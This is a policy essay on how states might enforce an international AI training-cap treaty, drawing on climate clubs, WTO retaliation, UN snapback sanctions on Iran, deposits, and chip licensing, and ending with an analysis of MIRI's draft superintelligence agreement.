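Enforcers can also gain from the tariff itself. When a large buyer taxes imports, foreign sellers lower their prices to keep some of its business. The buyer's consumers still pay more once the tariff is added, but if it is small, the lower pre-tariff prices and the tax revenue outweigh this. Nordhaus assumes that the country's net gain is a quadratic function of the tariff rate. If a tariff at rate *t* gains a country *at* − *bt*², the gain is largest at *a*/2*b* and becomes a loss above *a*/*b*, so the enforcer gains at any rate below twice the most profitable one.

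In one example, the other rich countries have formed a club with a carbon price of $25, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are annual gains in billions of 2011 dollars.

| Tariff on non-members | United States stays out | United States joins | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States gains by taxing the remaining outsiders, a gain that disappears once everyone has joined. The United States also avoids losing $15.6 billion to the club's tariffs.

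Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tried 44 combinations of tariff and carbon price. Without a tariff, no region joined the climate club. With a carbon price of $25, a 3 percent tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. A price of $50 required a tariff of about 5 percent. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff. With moderate tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average global carbon price than the $50 target, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff. A very strict AI cap might similarly produce less restraint than a looser one.

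Nordhaus's model assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and he wanted to amend trade law to allow the tariffs and prohibit retaliation. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, instead let outsiders retaliate with their own trade taxes. The founding members move first, and the other countries then decide whether to join. For each set of founders, their model finds the highest carbon price at which every country still joins.

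If the European Union starts the club alone, it achieves 33 percent of the ideal cut in emissions. With the United States as a second founder, the carbon price can rise to $53 and emissions fall by 18.6 percent, about 45 percent of the ideal cut. Adding China raises the price to $89 and the cut to 28 percent, or 68 percent of the ideal. Taxing imports according to the carbon released in making them achieves only 3.4 percent, partly because the tax is based on an industry average, so no single foreign firm can lower its bill by cutting its own emissions. A threat against the whole country gives its government a reason to change the law.

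These results depend on the founders carrying out their threat. Eichner and Pethig (2015) studied an embargo on free riders in a model of trade and fuel use. In some cases the embargo would have held a global agreement together, but imposing it would not have been worthwhile for the members. Payments among the members made the threat credible in some of these cases.

It is also uncertain whether world trade rules allow such measures. Barrett thought the Montreal Protocol's trade ban probably broke those rules, though nobody had complained. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) outlines a club meant to comply with them but acknowledges that the club raises unsettled legal questions.

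Profitable tariffs are probably too small to stop an AI breakout. Outside Nordhaus's club, the United States would have lost $15.6 billion, about 0.1 percent of its output in 2011. That loss could persuade it to accept a carbon price that would cost it $8.2 billion, but would matter little to a government that expected a decisive military lead. If the tariff were high enough to matter, enforcers would no longer profit from it. A club would work better on states with less at stake, which might join and help enforce the treaty to keep their trade.

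An AI club could withhold other things besides trade in general:

| Benefit withheld | What members lose by withholding it | How soon it hurts the violator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Sales, unless other buyers are waiting | Months or years | The violator can use chips it already has |
| Rented computing time | Rent, until another customer takes the machines | Within hours | The violator can train in its own data centers |
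| Access to members' markets | Cheaper or better AI services | Once it has something to sell | A secret or military project needs no customers |
| Use of members' best AI models | Subscription fees | At once | The violator probably has good models too |

An enforcer loses less by refusing to sell chips to a violator when chips are scarce. If Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, it can sell the chips the violator ordered to the next customer at almost the same price, but if chips are plentiful, it loses the sale.

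The table also suggests that the United States and China would be hardest to punish, since they could do without most of these benefits for a time. A country that rents its computing power abroad and exports AI services could lose a great deal. States without large AI companies would need a different bargain, since a cap would require little of them. Iverson (2024) proposes a climate club with two tiers, in which the United States and the European Union set a high carbon price and other countries must match a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. The club would achieve about a third of the ideal cut in emissions. In an AI treaty, the second tier might only have to refuse to host or supply forbidden training runs.

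### Paying enforcers for their losses

If punishment can't be made profitable, the states that benefit from it could at least share the economic cost. The UN Charter contains a weak version of this idea. Under Article 50, a state that faces special economic problems from carrying out Security Council measures has the right to consult the Council about a solution, but no right to compensation.

The United Nations' *Economic Assistance to States* (1993) describes what came of these consultations. After the Council imposed sanctions on Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s, Malawi said that its location caused it special difficulties, and Portugal asked for compensation on behalf of Mozambique, then its colony. The Council did nothing specific for either, though it had reason to be wary of Portugal, which was itself helping Rhodesia evade the sanctions. The Council did send a mission to assess Zambia's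 needs, and donors fully covered Zambia's capital costs for 1973, but UN bodies kept reporting that aid to the country fell short.

After the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, 21 states invoked Article 50, more than ever before, and put their combined losses at over $30 billion. A committee examined each case and appealed to donors for help, but in March 1991 the 21 states complained that the response did not meet their needs. Jordan, which had depended heavily on trade with Iraq, received special attention. Eight years later its representative was still arguing that it was unfair to expect a country to bear the costs of sanctions just because it was the target's neighbor or trading partner (United Nations, 1999).

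The United States warned in the same debate that requiring assessments before sanctions took effect would weaken the sanctions (United Nations, *Affected States Urge Consultation, Preliminary Assessment and Hardship Exceptions*, 1999). This is a reasonable concern for AI too, but a treaty could avoid the delay by setting a formula in advance and auditing after payment.

The money would also need to be available before punishment begins. Appeals under Article 50 went out after states had borne their losses, when donors could no longer gain anything by persuading those states to take part. In the ten-state example, a state that acts alone loses 28 and gains 10, so a promise of slightly more than 18 would make it willing to act. But it would still rather let another state volunteer. Only a payment of the full 28 makes the enforcer as well off as the others and removes its reason to wait. If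 all ten states paid equally into the fund, each would contribute 2.8.

Full compensation gives an enforcer no reason to limit its losses, and the enforcer may also exaggerate them. The $30 billion figure was the claimants' own estimate. Covering 90 percent of losses would give enforcers a reason to limit them, but would leave each enforcer slightly worse off than a state that abstained.

Paying into the fund is itself a public good, as the laboratory experiments with punishment funds showed. A partial solution is to reserve the profits on the violator's frozen assets for enforcers, much as the G7 used profits on frozen Russian assets to support Ukraine. This would work only if the violator kept enough assets where the enforcers could freeze them.

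Nordhaus rejected payments among club members for another reason, which is that no division of the gains would last. Suppose three countries gain 300 by cooperating and a majority decides how to divide it. They might start with 100 each, but two could then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then offer one of them a better deal, and the bargaining would continue. Enforcers negotiating compensation during a crisis would face the same temptation. A formula agreed in advance would help if a majority could not rewrite it after learning who had lost most.

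### Selling the right to retaliate

Another way to help a weak enforcer is to let it sell its right to punish. A WTO member that wins a case may raise tariffs on the violator if the violator does not change its policy. But ECDPM's *WTO Retaliation Rights for Developing Countries* points to Antigua and Barbuda, which won a case against the United States over gambling but could not force it to comply. Antigua buys too little from the United States for its tariffs to hurt. In 2002 Mexico proposed letting such countries transfer their right to a member that could use it. WTO members have not adopted the idea.

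Bagwell, Mavroidis and Staiger (2007), in *Auctioning countermeasures in the WTO*, analyzed what would happen if the victim auctioned its right. An earlier version, *The Case for Auctioning Countermeasures in the WTO* (2003), contains a model in which two countries import the same good from the violator. Call their tariffs *t*₁ and *t*₂. The violator's export price is then

*P* = (1 − *t*₁ − *t*₂)/2.

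Without tariffs, the price is 0.5. If the first country buys the right to retaliate and imposes a tariff of 0.2, the price falls to 0.4, and the second country gets cheaper imports without doing anything. If both governments care only about national income, then under the model's formulas the first country gains 0.01, the second gains 0.03, and the violator loses 0.05. Because the bystander gains more than the enforcer, each country would like the other to buy the right. Bagwell and colleagues showed that the auction can attract no bids for this reason, even though both countries would benefit from retaliation.

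A government that favors its own producers has more reason to bid for the right to retaliate, because the tariff raises the prices they can charge at home. If it gives their profits double weight, retaliating is worth 0.035 to it, compared with only 0.005 if the other country retaliates. The violator's strongest commercial rivals might therefore become its most reliable punishers.

The result changes if the violator can bid to cancel the right. The violator would bear the whole loss of 0.05 if the right were used, which is more than the other two would gain together, so it always wins the bidding. The victim then receives money and nobody raises a tariff.

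If the violator won the auction, its payment could fairly settle a trade dispute, where money can make up for lost sales. Under an AI treaty, accepting its bid would amount to selling permission to finish a dangerous training run. The drafters would have to exclude the violator from the auction, but there might then be no bids. Money from the violator would be acceptable only as compensation after it had stopped the run and deleted the model.

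### Chips that need a license to keep working

All the penalties described so far require somebody to give up trade, collect money or find a buyer. Chip design might reduce that burden much further. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a second processor that checks and enforces rules on how the chip may be used. A protective enclosure would disable the device if someone tampered with it. One possible rule is an operating license that expires, so the chip stops working unless whoever controls the license renews it.

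Refusing to renew a license is much cheaper than an embargo, because the seller has already received its money. It also works on chips that are already installed, which an embargo does not. It weakens the link Barrett described, since switching off a huge data center doesn't have to cost the enforcer more than switching off a small one. If this reduced the total cost of stopping the violator from 28 to 4, any of the ten states could act alone and still gain 6.

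A shutdown would still have drawbacks for the enforcer. The violator could retaliate by other means, such as cutting off rare earths. If the same chips ran hospitals or payment systems, a shutdown would harm people uninvolved in the violation, and companies abroad that relied on the chips would press their governments to relent. Future buyers might also look for chips that no foreign government could switch off. Limiting the shutdown to large training clusters would reduce the harm, but the chips would have to detect reliably how they were being used.

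The choice of who holds the keys determines how many states can punish. If *n* states hold keys and *m* of them must sign to renew a license, it takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals to stop the chips. With ten key holders:

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | One hostile state can shut down an innocent one |
| 8 | 3 | Three allies can do so |
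| 5 | 6 | Abstainers and the violator's friends can keep the chips running |
| 1 | 10 | The violator can renew its own license if it holds a key |

No required number of signatures protects against both abuse and breakout. A government that feared abuse would want a low number, while one that feared a breakout would want a high one. The United States and China would each have to let foreigners help decide whether their most valuable data centers kept running, which may be harder to accept than the cap itself.

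They would also have to believe that the chip contained no hidden switch. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. They suggest an international review of existing designs, or a new one that rivals develop together, with engineers justifying every choice. Alternatively, two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. This might raise the cost of the security features from about 5 percent of the chip's price to about 10 percent. Aarne and Petrie warn against letting one bloc alone make the processor for another's chips, because it could use a deliberate flaw in the licensing system to restrict them.

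Factories would need monitoring too. Aarne and Petrie propose placing inspectors on site, randomly assigning chips to testing centers and customers, and examining about one in 1,000 finished devices in detail. If a share *p* of devices is tested and *n* devices are compromised, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of one in 1,000, that chance is 63 percent for 1,000 compromised chips and more than 99.9 percent for 10,000. A state would therefore struggle to get a whole training cluster of compromised chips past the inspectors. But the chance of catching a single compromised device is only 0.1 percent, and one may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system.

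Much of this did not yet exist when Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025. Security processors and open-source designs for them were available, but commercial versions were not built to withstand a determined government. Physical protection was the weakest part, because engineers can't verify an enclosure mathematically as they can some software. There was no agreed international standard, no body to oversee production and no registry of factories, chips and data centers. Aarne and Petrie think a basic system could grow fairly quickly but a very secure one would take longer.

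Chips without the mechanism would remain a problem after the new ones went on sale, because governments would have to register them and could not switch them off remotely. A state planning to break the treaty would have a strong reason to stockpile old chips or to make its own, which China is already learning to do. Until the old chips wore out or became too slow to matter, enforcers would still need penalties that hurt their own interests too.

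## Making punishment automatic and abstention costly

Even a penalty that does little harm to the states imposing it can go unused, because some government has to decide to impose it. A treaty can instead make the penalty take effect unless states vote to stop it. It can also penalize a state that doesn't join in the punishment.

### Reverse consensus in the WTO

Before the WTO opened in 1995, countries settled trade disputes under an earlier treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. A panel could find that a country had broken the rules, but its report had no force until every member accepted it, so the losing country could block it. *Arrested Norm Development* recounts that the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, admitted in 1988 that this veto might seem "illogical".

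The WTO's dispute procedures, published on EUR-Lex, generally require consensus for decisions but reverse that rule for the main steps. Members set up a panel, adopt its report and authorize retaliation unless every member present objects. The winning country would have to join in that objection, so in practice nobody can block these steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)* calls them automatic.

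WTO members comply with the vast majority of dispute reports, according to *WTO Retaliation Effectiveness and Purposes* (2025). But Taylor, a law professor, found that some losing countries had exploited gaps in the rules to delay compliance for long periods, and a few had never complied.

Reverse consensus makes only the permission to retaliate automatic. The state that wins the dispute must still decide whether to raise its own tariffs, and, like Antigua, it may be too small for those tariffs to hurt the violator. Under an AI treaty, automatic permission would stop the violator's allies from vetoing sanctions, but it would not give any state a reason to impose them.

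The system also needed judges, and members still appointed them by ordinary consensus. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which by December 2019 had too few judges to hear cases. A losing country could then keep the panel's report from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody could decide. The EU, China and others agreed in 2020 to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the agreement binds only the members that accept it.

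### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions through Resolution 2231. If Iran broke the deal, Russia or China might veto new sanctions, so the resolution had the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted rather than whether to reimpose them. Sievers and Daws (2020), in an update to *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, report that some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto".

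| | Ordinary vote | Snapback vote |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the Council | Should it impose sanctions? | Should it keep sanctions lifted? |
| A permanent member votes no | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Fewer than nine members vote yes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| The Council does nothing | No sanctions | Sanctions return after 30 days |

Any country in the Iran nuclear deal could start the process of restoring UN sanctions by notifying the Security Council of "significant non-performance". France, Germany and Britain did so on August 28, 2025 (United Nations, *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)*, 2025). On September 19 the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favor, nine members voted against, and two abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue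 Iran Sanctions Relief*). A second attempt to extend the relief failed by the same margin a week later (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions returned at the end of September 27, although two permanent members, Russia and China, opposed them.

A government still had to trigger snapback. France told the Council that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019. The three European governments began the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not trigger snapback until seven weeks before their power to do so was due to expire. They were still hoping to negotiate, so this was probably not free riding, but a similar delay would be too long for an AI treaty.

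An earlier attempt to use snapback under the same resolution had failed. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that leaving the deal had not affected its right to do so under the resolution. Most Council members disagreed. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government applied them. Snapback worked better in 2025 because most members accepted that the Europeans were entitled to use it.

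Russia, China and Iran called the European notification "null and void" and maintained that Resolution 2231 had expired on October 18, 2025. They could not stop the sanctions from legally returning, but Russia and China could obstruct the committee that oversees them, because it decides by consensus. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee held no meetings in its first nine months and approved none of the eight experts proposed to monitor the sanctions. When the committee considered 13 requests to exempt assets from the freeze, China and Russia wrote each time that they did not consider themselves bound.

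The Iran dispute then spread to unrelated work. By August 2026 the Council had gone eight months without agreeing who should lead its committees, the longest such delay in its history (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). Another cause of the delay was the United States' opposition to Colombia's bid to lead the committee on Haiti (Security Council Report, 2026, *July 2026 Monthly Forecast*).

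On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal, supported by 11 Security Council members, to extend the mandate of the experts monitoring UN sanctions on Iran (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The sanctions remain in force (Associated Press, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*), but the UN has no independent panel to report who is breaking them. The United States accuses Russia of violating them, for instance by giving Iran attack helicopters in January 2026 (VOA). By October, the United States was pressing for a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

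Russia and China openly oppose these sanctions, and snapback, which was designed to stop them from blocking a penalty, could not make them help impose it. It had more effect on governments that wanted legal cover. The EU restored its own sanctions within days. Turkey, which refuses to join sanctions on Russia because the UN has not approved them, froze the assets of a list of Iranian people and companies. Snapback seems to have removed Turkey's excuse for abstaining.

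Its effect on Iran's behavior is much harder to judge, because it came three months after the first American and Israeli strikes and five months before a second war. The obstruction afterwards had a clearer cause, since Resolution 2231 reversed the vote on sanctions but still required consensus to appoint experts. Sievers and Daws describe negative consensus, a remedy that a few sanctions committees have tried, in which a decision passes unless every member rejects it. Drafters could also name the experts when they write the treaty.

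### Acting only if everyone acts

States can also discourage abstention by making the whole punishment depend on each of them. Suppose the ten states agree that none will act unless all ten do. A state that abstains then gets 0 instead of the 7.2 it would get by joining, so no state can free ride.

If one of them abstains anyway, the other nine get 0 each by keeping to the rule or 6.89 each by ignoring it, so they would rather ignore it. The abstainer knows this and collects its full 10. Every threshold from four to nine is not credible for the same reason, so the largest credible one is three, the size of the stable group in the cartel models.

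The threat can work even if it is only plausible. If a state thinks the other nine would give up with probability *h* if it abstained, abstaining is worth 10(1 − *h*) to it and joining is worth 7.2. It joins if *h* is at least 28 percent. The nine might seem more likely to give up if their parliaments had authorized sanctions only on condition that all ten took part, since going ahead without the tenth would then require new laws, which would take months to pass.

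But a credible unanimity rule gives each state a veto. If each of the ten states joins with an independent probability of 95 percent, all ten join only 60 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold to eight raises the chance of success to 99 percent, but each state's choice then decides the outcome only about 6 percent of the time, so each would do better by abstaining.

A state whose participation is essential can also demand concessions in return for joining. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if the industrialized countries that ratified it had produced at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States withdrew in 2001, most of the others went ahead, much as the nine states would. But they could no longer reach the threshold without Russia, which ratified in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support its entry into the WTO.

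### How merchant guilds enforced embargoes

States can also punish an abstainer directly. An abstainer saves 2.8, so a penalty of 3 outweighs the saving only if the penalty is nearly certain. If the chance of being penalized is one in two, the penalty has to exceed 5.6. Both amounts are much smaller than the 28 needed to stop the violator, but someone still has to impose the penalty.

Medieval merchants faced this problem when they traded abroad. A ruler who promised to protect them might later seize their goods or let others rob them. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994), Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast used a repeated game to show why a boycott by the victims alone would not deter this. When many merchants trade in a city, losing a few of them hardly hurts the ruler. A boycott by all of them would hurt, but it would also make any cargo that still arrived more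 valuable, so the ruler could offer a good price to anyone who broke the boycott. Argentina got such a price from the Soviet Union in 1980.

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued that merchant guilds solved this free-rider problem by punishing members who traded during an embargo. In 1284 a group of German trading cities stopped selling grain and beer to Norway. Bremen refused to take part, and the other cities shut its merchants out of their trading posts abroad. Norway ran short of food and gave in. Bremen did not rejoin the cities' league, the Hanse, until 1358. When the league imposed an embargo on Flanders that year, it threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant that broke it.

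The cities could exclude Bremen because they controlled something it needed and lost little by keeping it to themselves. They may even have profited from having one less competitor. The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie, in *Institutions and European Trade* (2011), contends that merchant guilds existed mainly to keep out competitors and often did trade more harm than good. If so, the same privileges that made enforcement worthwhile for the guilds also gave them a reason to abuse it.

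### Secondary sanctions

The United States does something similar with access to dollars. Its secondary sanctions penalize third parties that keep dealing with a sanctioned state, usually by cutting them off from American banks or markets. Under a law passed in December 2011, foreign banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank risked sanctions unless their countries significantly reduced their purchases of Iranian oil. Twenty countries had qualified for this exemption by mid-2012. Iran's oil exports fell by about half over two years, partly because the EU had imposed its own embargo.

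The threat works even on companies whose governments oppose the sanctions. When the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, the EU barred European companies from obeying the restored American sanctions. But the companies had to choose between the small Iranian market and the very large American one. The French oil company Total abandoned a large Iranian gas project, and trade between the EU and Iran fell from about €20 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

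The United States can benefit from threatening to penalize states that refuse to share the burden. In the example, the large state gains 40 from stopping the violator and would otherwise have to contribute the full 28. If the other nine states share the burden equally with it, it contributes 2.8 and saves 25.2. Even if it had to penalize all nine at a loss of 1 each, it would lose 9, which is less than it hoped to save. However, as with the threat in Thompson's game, it may not want to carry out the threat once a state has refused.

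The penalty is also much weaker against those who need dollars least. Small Chinese refineries, many with little business in the West, have bought most of Iran's exported oil in recent years despite American sanctions. Politics also affects who gets punished. In August 2025 the United States put an extra 25 percent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, but it imposed no such tariff on China, which was buying more and could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

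A large state that penalizes abstainers also decides who counts as an abstainer. In 2018, European governments wanted the Iran nuclear deal to survive and thought the US sanctions were wrong, so they were not free riding when they declined to join them. Under an AI treaty, a neutral body could certify the violation before anyone penalized a third party for trading with the violator. That would keep a large state from presenting its own dispute as everyone's, though it would delay punishment.

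### Deposits

States could instead pay the penalty in advance. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, analyzed a scheme in which each member of a group first pays a deposit. If everyone pays, each member then decides whether to contribute to the public good, and those who don't contribute lose their deposits. If anyone refuses to pay the deposit, the scheme does not take effect and the rest get their money back.

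In the ten-state example, a deposit of 3 is enough. If one state abstained, the other nine would each pay 3.11 to stop the violator and receive a ninth of the forfeited deposit, or 0.33. Each would then bear a net cost of 2.78, slightly less than if the tenth state had helped. The nine therefore have no reason to forgive the abstainer, which makes the penalty renegotiation-proof. Nobody has to collect the penalty either, because the deposit has already been paid.

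Getting all ten states to pay the deposit is harder. Each is supposed to pay because its refusal would leave everyone with nothing. But the other nine would gain by punishing the violator even without a deposit scheme, so a state could refuse to pay and count on them to punish. Deposits work better if states have to pay when they sign the treaty, before they know who will violate it, and if the treaty brings them something else they want.

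The holder of the money must be willing to pay it out when the rules require and able to refuse a government that demands it back. A bank in one member state is exposed to that state's courts and government. Iran and the United States found a workable arrangement in 1981, after the hostage crisis. They put $1 billion of Iranian money into an account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank, with Algeria's central bank as the intermediary, and a tribunal in The Hague decided which American claims the account should pay. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. It did so for about a decade and then stopped. The tribunal ruled in 2000 that Iran had broken its obligation. Claimants were paid from the money already in the account, but any further deposits depended on Iran's cooperation.

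A deposit could also help deter the original violation. In the earlier breakout example, deterrence required an 83 percent chance of detection and response. If a violator stopped in time also forfeited a deposit of 14, it would end up with −10 instead of 4, and the necessary chance would fall to 60 percent (30/50). But if inspectors detected the training run and nobody stopped it, the violator would lose the 14 but keep the other 26 of the 40 it gained by breaking out, more than the 10 it would get by complying.

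### The case against rigid enforcement

Automatic penalties turn inspectors' mistakes into sanctions on innocent states. Suppose 1 percent of the states inspected in a year are cheating, and inspectors catch 90 percent of the cheats but wrongly accuse 2 percent of the honest states. In 10,000 inspections they would make 90 correct accusations and 198 false ones, so only 31 percent of the accused would be guilty. If a second, independent inspection with the same error rates had to confirm each accusation before a penalty, 95 percent of those penalized would be guilty. But the second inspection would take time and let 19 percent of the cheats escape instead of 10 percent.

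Governments can also avoid an automatic penalty by refusing to make the finding that triggers it. American law cuts off most aid to a government after a military coup against an elected leader. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the Obama administration decided it did not have to determine whether this was a coup, so the law did not apply. Under an AI treaty with automatic sanctions, a government unwilling to give up its trade with a violator might press inspectors to call their evidence inconclusive. This pressure would increase with the cost of the sanctions to that government.

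Flexibility is useful, but more so for states that abstain from punishment than for states that violate the treaty. Trade agreements often let a country temporarily suspend a commitment if imports are harming one of its industries, and this probably keeps some governments from leaving. Letting a state temporarily exceed a training cap could be disastrous, but letting a state pay 2.8 into a common fund instead of joining an embargo would do little harm if enough of the others could cut off the violator's supplies.

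Penalties may also weaken states' other reasons to cooperate. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Stephan and Robert Scott draw on studies of private contracts in which coercion appeared to crowd out voluntary cooperation. They infer that some international agreements would do better with little or no outside enforcement, but think the best arrangement depends on an agreement's aims and setting.

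*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, shows how crowding out can happen. It reports an experiment at ten day care centers in Haifa, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. A fine of 1 for abstaining from sanctions might similarly let a government feel that it had done its part while saving 1.8. The danger is smaller if the fine is larger than 2.8, and it exists only if governments felt some obligation to begin with.

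The broadest objection to relying on penalties is Abram and Antonia Chayes's view that treaties rarely need them. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they argued that states fall short mostly because the treaty text is ambiguous, because they lack money or skilled officials, or because change takes time. The Chayeses thought sanctions too expensive and too selectively applied to deal with such failures, and preferred reporting, technical help and persistent discussion.

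George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom based their reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty usually gives a state more to gain by cheating, so it needs a larger penalty. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore poor evidence that deep ones don't need enforcement.

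Both sides could cite the case of a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. American intelligence found it in 1983. The United States stayed in the treaty, imposed no sanctions, and kept raising the matter in talks. It also made clear that it would not sign a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the dispute was resolved, which was a kind of penalty. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

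Six years of patient pressure were tolerable because the radar was unfinished and gave no decisive advantage. A training cap would be a deep commitment in the sense Downs and his colleagues meant, and a state that hid a huge training run would almost certainly understand the rules, so their argument is stronger for that case. The Chayeses' approach suits late reports, disputes over how to count chips, and abstainers that lack the means to help.

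Strict penalties can also keep states from joining. If the treaty fines only its own members for abstaining, a state that never signs avoids both the fine and the 2.8 it would lose by punishing, and still gets 10 when the others stop the violator. The members can prevent this by making membership worth at least 2.8 more than staying out, or by penalizing outsiders too. Neither method is likely to work on a state powerful enough to do without the treaty. Russia and China voted for snapback sanctions on Iran in 2015, but a training cap would require China and the United States to accept automatic penalties against themselves.

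## Who would punish under the AI agreements proposed so far

The most detailed draft of an AI agreement lets every party punish a violator but obliges none to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025; republished in conference proceedings in July 2026), gives its full text with notes on each article. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that DeepSeek-R1 and other existing models already exceed. Parties would also have to move all but their smallest groups of AI chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor.

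### Permission without a duty

Under Article XI, a party that suspects another of a violation first asks it for an explanation, due within five days. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, an Executive Council can investigate. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, order the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions." Scher and colleagues kept the deadlines short, hoping states would wait for a ruling before acting.

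But states do not have to wait. Article XII lets any party take Protective Actions once it has credible evidence that somebody is breaking the agreement's limits to build superintelligence. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency the state must try milder measures first. It must also announce its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council reviews the action afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation.

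That promise would reduce *p*, the political loss an enforcer suffers in Thompson's model when other states object. The enforcer would still bear its other losses, and nobody would reimburse it. The promise might also make strikes too easy. In the earlier example, a state with 40 points at stake lost 8 by bombing a suspected site, so it bombed once it was 20 percent sure of a violation (8/40). If 3 of those 8 points came from other states' reprisals, the promise would lower the threshold to 12.5 percent (5/40).

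The wording gives more protection to a state that bombs the violator than to one that imposes sanctions. Article XII lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans among the milder measures that come before Protective Actions, so on a literal reading the promise not to retaliate doesn't cover them. This is probably an oversight, since MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement counts sanctions among the actions that Article XII authorizes. The gap still matters because sanctions are more vulnerable to free riding than a strike is.

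A party that left punishment to others would risk almost nothing, because ignoring the Council's call for sanctions would not break the agreement. When other parties act against a state outside the agreement, a party must "assist, or not impede" them, so it can comply by doing nothing.

Chips are an important exception. Transfers of advanced chips need the approval of a technical body, and Article VIII forbids parties to fund, host or equip prohibited research. A country that sold chips to a violator while others refused would therefore become a violator too. The draft thus covers a country that abstains from punishment and takes over the enforcers' lost sales of AI hardware, but not one that keeps buying the violator's oil or cars.

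Monitoring countries outside the agreement for violations is voluntary too. Scher and colleagues considered it unnecessary to require surveillance because superintelligence would threaten every state, which gives each a strong reason to watch for it. But MIRI acknowledges elsewhere that the cost of monitoring outsiders could discourage small countries from joining, and suggests that richer parties pay more of it. A small country may lack the means, but it can also expect American and Chinese intelligence agencies to be watching anyway.

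### When the violator sits on the Council

At first the Council would consist of the United States and China, and MIRI says it might never include anyone else. It would act by unanimous consensus. If China suspected the United States of a secret training run and asked for a challenge inspection, the United States could refuse, because the Council has to approve the inspection. If the United States agreed, it could still reject particular inspectors, because the inspected state must approve the team. Unless the rules made an accused member stand aside, the United States could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement and veto any decision by the technical body to deny it chips.

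China could then fall back on Article XII, which requires no vote. But it would have to sabotage or attack the data centers of a nuclear power, or persuade other countries to join sanctions they are not obliged to impose. The Council's review would probably deadlock, since China would not condemn its own action and the United States would not approve it.

Scher and colleagues gave the two countries this position because any AI agreement depends on their participation. One advantage of a core of two is that if either breaks the agreement, the other knows that nobody else is strong enough to respond in its place, much as in Gan's model. Each would also run its own verification and receive everything the technical body learned, so it would have a good chance of noticing a breach. But it would have far fewer ways to stop a breach without force than to detect one.

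An earlier version of the draft, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the great powers less protection. Its Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and none has a veto. Eight votes could approve an inspection of an American site. Article XII also has the Council report each Protective Action to a conference of all the parties. But here too, a party "may" take such action but doesn't have to. The parties fund a central agency through contributions based on the UN's scale, but these don't cover enforcers' losses. The later version dropped the strong central agency and relied on the two powers' own intelligence services instead.

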